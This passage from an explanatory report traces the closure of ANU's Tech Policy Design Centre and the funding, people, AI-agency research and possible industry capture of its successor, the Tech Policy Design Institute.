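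The College of Law, the obvious source of replacement money, was itself being reorganised. From 1 January 2025 it was to become the College of Law, Governance and Policy and take in the Crawford School of Public Policy, the School of Regulation and Global Governance, and a centre for epidemiology and population health. Bell's paper listed "targeted reductions if necessary" among the college's tasks for 2025. There is no sign that anyone asked the dean to fund the Centre, and he would have found it hard to take on a new recurring cost.

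The reorganisation would have suited the Centre. ANU wanted the enlarged college to bring together expertise in law, regulation and public policy that governments could easily use. Two of the Centre's named partners, the School of Regulation and Global Governance and the National Security College, were moving into it. ANU therefore seems unlikely to have closed the Centre because it had lost interest in technology policy.

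Bell had promised in October that all 42 schools, centres and institutes in the colleges would stay. The closure did not break that promise, because the Centre was not one of the 42. An attachment to the Council paper lists exactly 42 academic units across the colleges, and the only one in the College of Law is the School of Law. The university's plan for its structure did not count the Centre as a unit, less than eight months after it had become a permanent centre "of the University".

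Permanent status did give the Centre a dean who publicly supported it, a board, and enough confidence to hire senior people and plan courses into 2025. ANU had also agreed to underwrite it, which normally means covering costs that other income does not. But the public record doesn't show an amount, a minimum period or any condition that would have stopped a later vice-chancellor from withdrawing its support. If the money came from the strategic fund, the guarantee could last only as long as that fund did.

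The number of jobs lost is also unknown, and the staff credits in the pilot reports don't reliably show how many people the Centre employed after the 2024 appointments. Major changes to employment at ANU require a formal proposal and consultation. Bell listed five such proposals for 2024, and none was specifically about the Centre. Ending a funding commitment or letting temporary contracts expire might not have required such a proposal, but the Centre's employment terms are not public.

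### "Axed" or the "end of a chapter"?

The news came out in Capital Brief's *ANU axes tech policy centre as financial troubles bite*, which reported that staff had learned the Centre would close "at the end of this month". The surviving copy is undated, but it refers back to ANU's announcement "in October", which suggests it was published in November or December 2024. Startup Daily's *Atlassian and government back tech policy think tank after ANU cans it* (2025) also places the closure in late 2024.

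A December closure fits the evidence slightly better than one on 30 November. The Tech Policy Design Centre released a podcast episode on 3 December, and its agreement with auDA ran until the end of that month. Neither point is decisive, because the podcast continued after the Centre closed and the agreement's end date may be a formality.

Capital Brief wrote that ANU had "axed" the Centre. Weaver called it the "end of a chapter" and said the work would continue outside the university. Both can be true, because ANU could withdraw its money without preventing her from taking the work elsewhere. Weaver also had good reason to sound confident while she was looking for new supporters. Information Age later wrote that the successor had been "spun out" of ANU, which makes the departure sound planned. Its publisher, the Australian Computer Society, was helping to fund the new institute. "Axed" is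 more accurate, because in February the plan had been to stay at ANU and teach there for at least two years.

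## What became of the Centre's people and work?

Johanna Weaver, Zoe Jay Hawkins and Sunita Kumar launched the Tech Policy Design Institute in Canberra on 20 January 2025. They kept the Centre's podcast, most of its advisers and its plan to teach tech policy. Without ANU's support, they turned to technology companies and government departments for money. In 2026, the Institute finished an assessment of Australia's position in AI.

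### Leaving ANU

The founders began setting up the Institute before the press reported the closure. Its legal entity, Tech Policy Ltd, dates from 16 October 2024, 13 days after Bell announced Renew ANU, according to Stoago's *What does Tech Policy Ltd do for the Australian Government?*, a profile compiled from public records. The company became a charity on 21 October, according to its entry in the official business register, ABN Lookup's *Current details for ABN 94 681 576 394*. The founders therefore probably knew by mid-October that the Centre might lose its funding, though setting up a company does not prove that ANU had already decided. In early January they registered "Tech Policy Design Centre" as a business name alongside the new one, presumably to stop others taking it.

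Weaver became chief executive, Hawkins chief strategy officer and Kumar chief operating officer, according to Global Woman Leader's *3 Women Form Australia's First Independent Tech Policy Think Tank* (2025). Hawkins had joined the Centre by early 2024 to lead its policy design. She had earlier advised Cabinet ministers and worked on Amazon's international public policy team, according to her profile on the OECD's AI policy website, *Zoe Hawkins*. Kumar was an entrepreneur with long experience of running organisations. It is unclear whether Simon Paul McAllister, whom the Centre had hired to design its courses, moved with them.

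Two of the titles have since changed. The podcast's credits listed Weaver as "Executive Director" by November 2025, and Hawkins's OECD profile lists her as Deputy Executive Director. The jobs seem much the same, since Weaver still led the Institute. Meredith Hodgman had become head of strategy by March 2026.

Kumar's current position is less clear. She attended an event for the Institute's funders in 2025, but she is not in the podcast's credits from that November or among the directors in 2026. She may still work there, since a chief operating officer need not be a director or work on a podcast.

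Teaching depended on a university more than any other part of the Centre's plan. A think tank can run short professional courses, but it would need an accredited partner to offer the master's degree Weaver had hoped for. In 2025 the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, Weaver's former employer, gave the Institute a $79,000 contract for "Cyber Tech Diplomatic Training". This subject was narrower than the general curriculum she had planned at ANU, and she already knew it well.

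The Institute also finished a map of the organisations involved in Australian tech policy, with an index showing which parts of the federal government are responsible for what. The Centre had been preparing a similar guide in 2022. Stilgherrian (2026), an Australian podcaster who interviewed Weaver and Hawkins that March, linked to the map.

### From advisory board to company directors

Seven of the nine people on the Centre's advisory board took roles at the Institute.

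| People | On the Centre's board in 2024? | Role at the Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Tobias Feakin, David Masters, Kate Pounder | Yes | Directors since the launch |
| Elanor Huntington | Yes | Special adviser at the launch, director by 2026 |
| Julie Inman Grant, Rod Sims, Brett Solomon | Yes | Special advisers at the launch |
| Anthony Connolly, Rory Medcalf | Yes | No known role |
| Audrey Tang, Frances Haugen | No | Special advisers at the launch |
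| Geraldine Chin Moody | No | Chair by 2026 |

Connolly and Medcalf both ran parts of ANU, so they had less reason to stay once the Centre left the university. Sims also had a post at ANU, but his experience as a regulator was probably more valuable to the Institute.

The newcomers gave the Institute a more international profile. Tang was Taiwan's first digital minister. Haugen is a former Facebook employee who gave journalists and the US authorities internal documents about the harm the company's products could do.

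The change in legal powers matters more than the change in names. The Centre's board could only advise, while ANU controlled the money. The Institute's directors are legally responsible for the company, including its finances. CivicGraph's *TECH POLICY LTD*, which draws on the charity register, lists seven directors in 2026. Two of them, Weaver and Hawkins, are on the staff, and Weaver is also the company secretary. The other five are from outside the staff.

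### Was it Australia's first?

When it launched, the Institute claimed to be the first independent think tank in Australia to specialise in tech policy, Startup Daily reported. Hawkins's OECD profile describes it as the country's "only" independent non-partisan think tank dedicated to the subject.

Other organisations were already doing similar work. The strongest example is Reset.Tech Australia, which took part in the Centre's 2022 interviews under the name Reset Australia. It researches digital platforms and campaigns about them, and it has been a charity since September 2019, according to ABN Lookup's *Current details for ABN 87 636 477 177*. The UWA Tech & Policy Lab, a University of Western Australia research centre on technology, law and governance, has a team of 20, according to its *About us* page.

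The claim holds only if "independent" excludes university centres, including the Institute's own predecessor, and "think tank" excludes groups that also campaign. These narrow definitions are defensible, but they mean the Institute was new mainly in its form.

### The Tech Policy Design Fund

The Institute raises money through a pooled fund, the Tech Policy Design Fund. Press coverage of the launch lists nine founding contributors, made up of two federal departments (Finance, and Industry, Science and Resources), six technology companies (Adobe, Amazon, Apple, Atlassian, Microsoft and Salesforce) and the Australian Computer Society. Microsoft had already sponsored the Centre's first report.

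Weaver said she would announce the full founding membership in Canberra on 10 February 2025. It is unclear whether she did so on that date, or who else joined. A launch event for the Fund took place in Sydney some time after May 2025, apparently at Salesforce's offices. In *Speech at Tech Policy Design Institute Fund launch*, the industry minister, Tim Ayres, praised the founders' "courage and leadership", said policymakers needed evidence-based material to argue over, and urged Australia to "lean in hard" to the opportunities of AI.

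None of the companies' contributions is public, but the values of some government contracts are. Stoago lists four contracts, all awarded by limited tender, which means the department approached its chosen supplier without an open competition.

| Purpose | Department | Value | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic training | Foreign Affairs and Trade | $79,000 | 2025 |
| Independent research report | Industry, Science and Resources | $28,000 | September to October 2025 |
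| Interactive digital tool to support policy development | Industry, Science and Resources | $220,000 | May to June 2026 |
| "Gold Tier" sponsorship of the Fund | Industry, Science and Resources | $100,000 | June 2026 to June 2027 |

Only the sponsorship contributes to the Fund, and the other three contracts pay for particular pieces of work. The phrase "Gold Tier" suggests that the Institute sells sponsorship at set levels, but the contract's title does not show what a gold sponsor receives. The contracts also do not show what the two departments paid as founding contributors in January 2025.

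### From "AI sovereignty" to "AI agency"

The Institute published its main research project, *From AI Sovereignty to AI Agency*, as a discussion paper in November 2025. Many governments say they want AI sovereignty, which can mean anything from keeping data inside the country to building a national model. The Institute argued that the term is too vague to guide policy and encourages people to treat power as all or nothing. A few firms and nations dominate the industry, so no country the size of Australia can make everything it needs.

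The Institute proposed "AI agency" instead. ACS's *From AI Sovereignty to AI Agency* (2025) defines this as a country's ability to keep four things in its dealings with AI: access, control, choice and leverage. For example, Australia has little agency in making accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run large AI models. Strict sovereignty would require the country to build its own, but it could also gain agency by finding several suppliers or by using something it has that the suppliers need.

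The Institute drafted a five-part tool to measure the idea. A typology lists 101 capabilities in six layers: infrastructure and resources, data, models and applications, innovation and adoption, skills, and governance. A national stocktake rates how developed each capability is in Australia. An "agency spectrum" places each one according to international access, domestic control, resilience and export leverage. The last two parts are scores for power and opportunity. The consultation questions suggest that these depend partly on how scarce a capability is worldwide and how feasible and desirable it would be for Australia to build more of it.

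The first stocktake found strong foundations in infrastructure, data and some kinds of model development, such as computer vision. Public-sector computing and work on model safety were still emerging, and the use of AI varied between industries. Australia had high agency in areas linked to infrastructure and adoption, but low agency in chips and some parts of model development. The Institute found little or no evidence for several capabilities.

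The Institute asked for comments by 15 December. Its survey accompanying the draft, *Have Your Say*, particularly sought the views of First Nations peoples, young people, people with disability and others often left out of such consultations. The Centre had developed its coordination model in the same way. Razavi (2026) presented the research at the Oxford Internet Institute in January, in *From AI Sovereignty to AI Agency*, so the work still had a university connection. The University of Oxford's notice for the talk credited the "Tech Policy Design Centre", which had closed a year earlier.

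The final version came out in June 2026, later than the "early 2026" the Institute had planned. Academic Jobs' *Australia's Universities Drive National AI Agency Assessment in Landmark TPDi Report* reports that more than 250 experts contributed and that Australia had "very high agency" in eight of 103 capabilities. The site is a recruitment business writing for universities, so its figures are more useful than its claims about how much universities shaped the work.

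The argument against treating sovereignty as all-or-nothing is persuasive, and a list of capabilities gives officials something concrete to debate. But "agency" combines things that can conflict. A country that rents all its computing from foreign companies may have excellent access but very little control, and a single position on a spectrum can hide that. The right balance depends on which risks a government fears most, and no scoring system can settle that political judgement.

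### Australia vs Social Media

Weaver's podcast, *Tech Mirror*, ran a five-part series in November 2025 on Australia's social media minimum age law. The law, which Parliament had passed a year earlier, requires platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent people under 16 from having accounts. It took effect on 10 December, two weeks after the last episode.

Weaver wrote and narrated the series, which covered the harms, the politics, the law, its implementation and the next steps in turn. In the second episode she examined how the law passed despite experts' reservations. Her guests included Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, whose office enforces the law, and Carly Kind, the Privacy Commissioner, who had argued in 2024 that "laws not bans" could make children safer. A journalist, a clinical psychologist, digital rights advocates and a member of eSafety's youth council also took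 part. The Tech Policy Design Institute's descriptions of the last four episodes list nobody from a social media company.

The final episode set out further priorities for government: privacy reform, a ban on unfair trading practices, competition codes and a digital duty of care, which would make platforms legally responsible for preventing foreseeable harm to their users.

The Institute's other work turned increasingly to geopolitics. In August 2025 Weaver and Hawkins published an essay in *Australian Foreign Affairs* calling for Australia to help shape the new global order and the technologies behind it. In February 2026 Hawkins set out three priorities for "middle powers", countries with some influence but much less than the United States or China. Weaver then recorded episodes on the AI summit in India, American technology policy and China. In July the philanthropic foundation Minderoo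 acknowledged the Institute among the organisations whose work had informed its *Submission on the Second Action Plan* (2026), on gender-based violence involving technology.

### Who could capture the Institute?

Most of the known contributors have a stake in the rules the Institute studies. Apple, Amazon and Microsoft could all face new obligations on competition or privacy. Masters is a director of the Institute and runs global policy for Atlassian, which helps fund it. Hawkins used to work for Amazon, another contributor. Inman Grant was a serving regulator when she became a special adviser to the Institute, which comments on her field. The podcast's episode descriptions mention her public office but not her link to the Institute.

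Weaver answered this concern at the launch, telling Startup Daily that having many kinds of funder protects the Institute by "preventing capture by any single group". This is a reasonable defence against one company threatening to withdraw its money, but it works less well against opinions that the contributors share. Six technology companies may disagree about app stores and still agree that regulation should be light. Weaver said that philanthropy and charities were also part of the model, but the press named no foundation, consumer group or trade union among the founding contributors. Gifts to the Institute have been tax-deductible since July 2025, which may have broadened its support.

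Other safeguards would help test her claim, such as a cap on each contributor's share, published amounts, or a rule that keeps directors out of decisions affecting their employers. Information Age and Startup Daily mentioned none of these in their coverage of the launch, and neither quoted anyone who objected to the funding. Charity regulation gives some protection by requiring the Institute to take reasonable steps to ensure its directors disclose conflicts of interest.

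The Institute's work gives mixed evidence about whether its funders influenced it. It promoted competition codes, which could affect Apple's app store, and stronger privacy law, which would affect every company in the Fund, so it was willing to support rules that its contributors might dislike. The age limit was less likely to upset contributors, since the companies behind Facebook, TikTok and YouTube were not among those named. Weaver also gave critics of a flagship government policy plenty of opportunity to make their case while taking government money.

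The AI agency paper is more awkward because its framework, in which a country can be powerful without owning its technology, suits companies that sell cloud computing and AI services to Australia. The argument may still be right, and the Institute did draw attention to Australia's dependence on others. But ACS also helped pay for the paper and took part in its peer review. The Institute acknowledged the funding, so readers can allow for it, but the review would be more convincing if none of the reviewers had a stake in the result.

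The industry department probably also paid for part of this project. Its research contract ended the month before the discussion paper appeared, and the $220,000 contract for a digital tool covers the weeks when the Institute finished the AI Agency Tool. If so, the department responsible for much of Australia's AI policy commissioned an assessment of how well Australia was doing.

The department may also be a dominant customer of the Institute. CivicGraph's *TECH POLICY LTD* (2026) classes the Institute as a medium charity, which means its annual revenue is between $500,000 and just under $3 million. The department's two 2026 contracts total $320,000, which could be from about a tenth to nearly two-thirds of a year's revenue. If the share is near two-thirds, the Institute would depend on a single funder almost as much as the Centre seems to have done.
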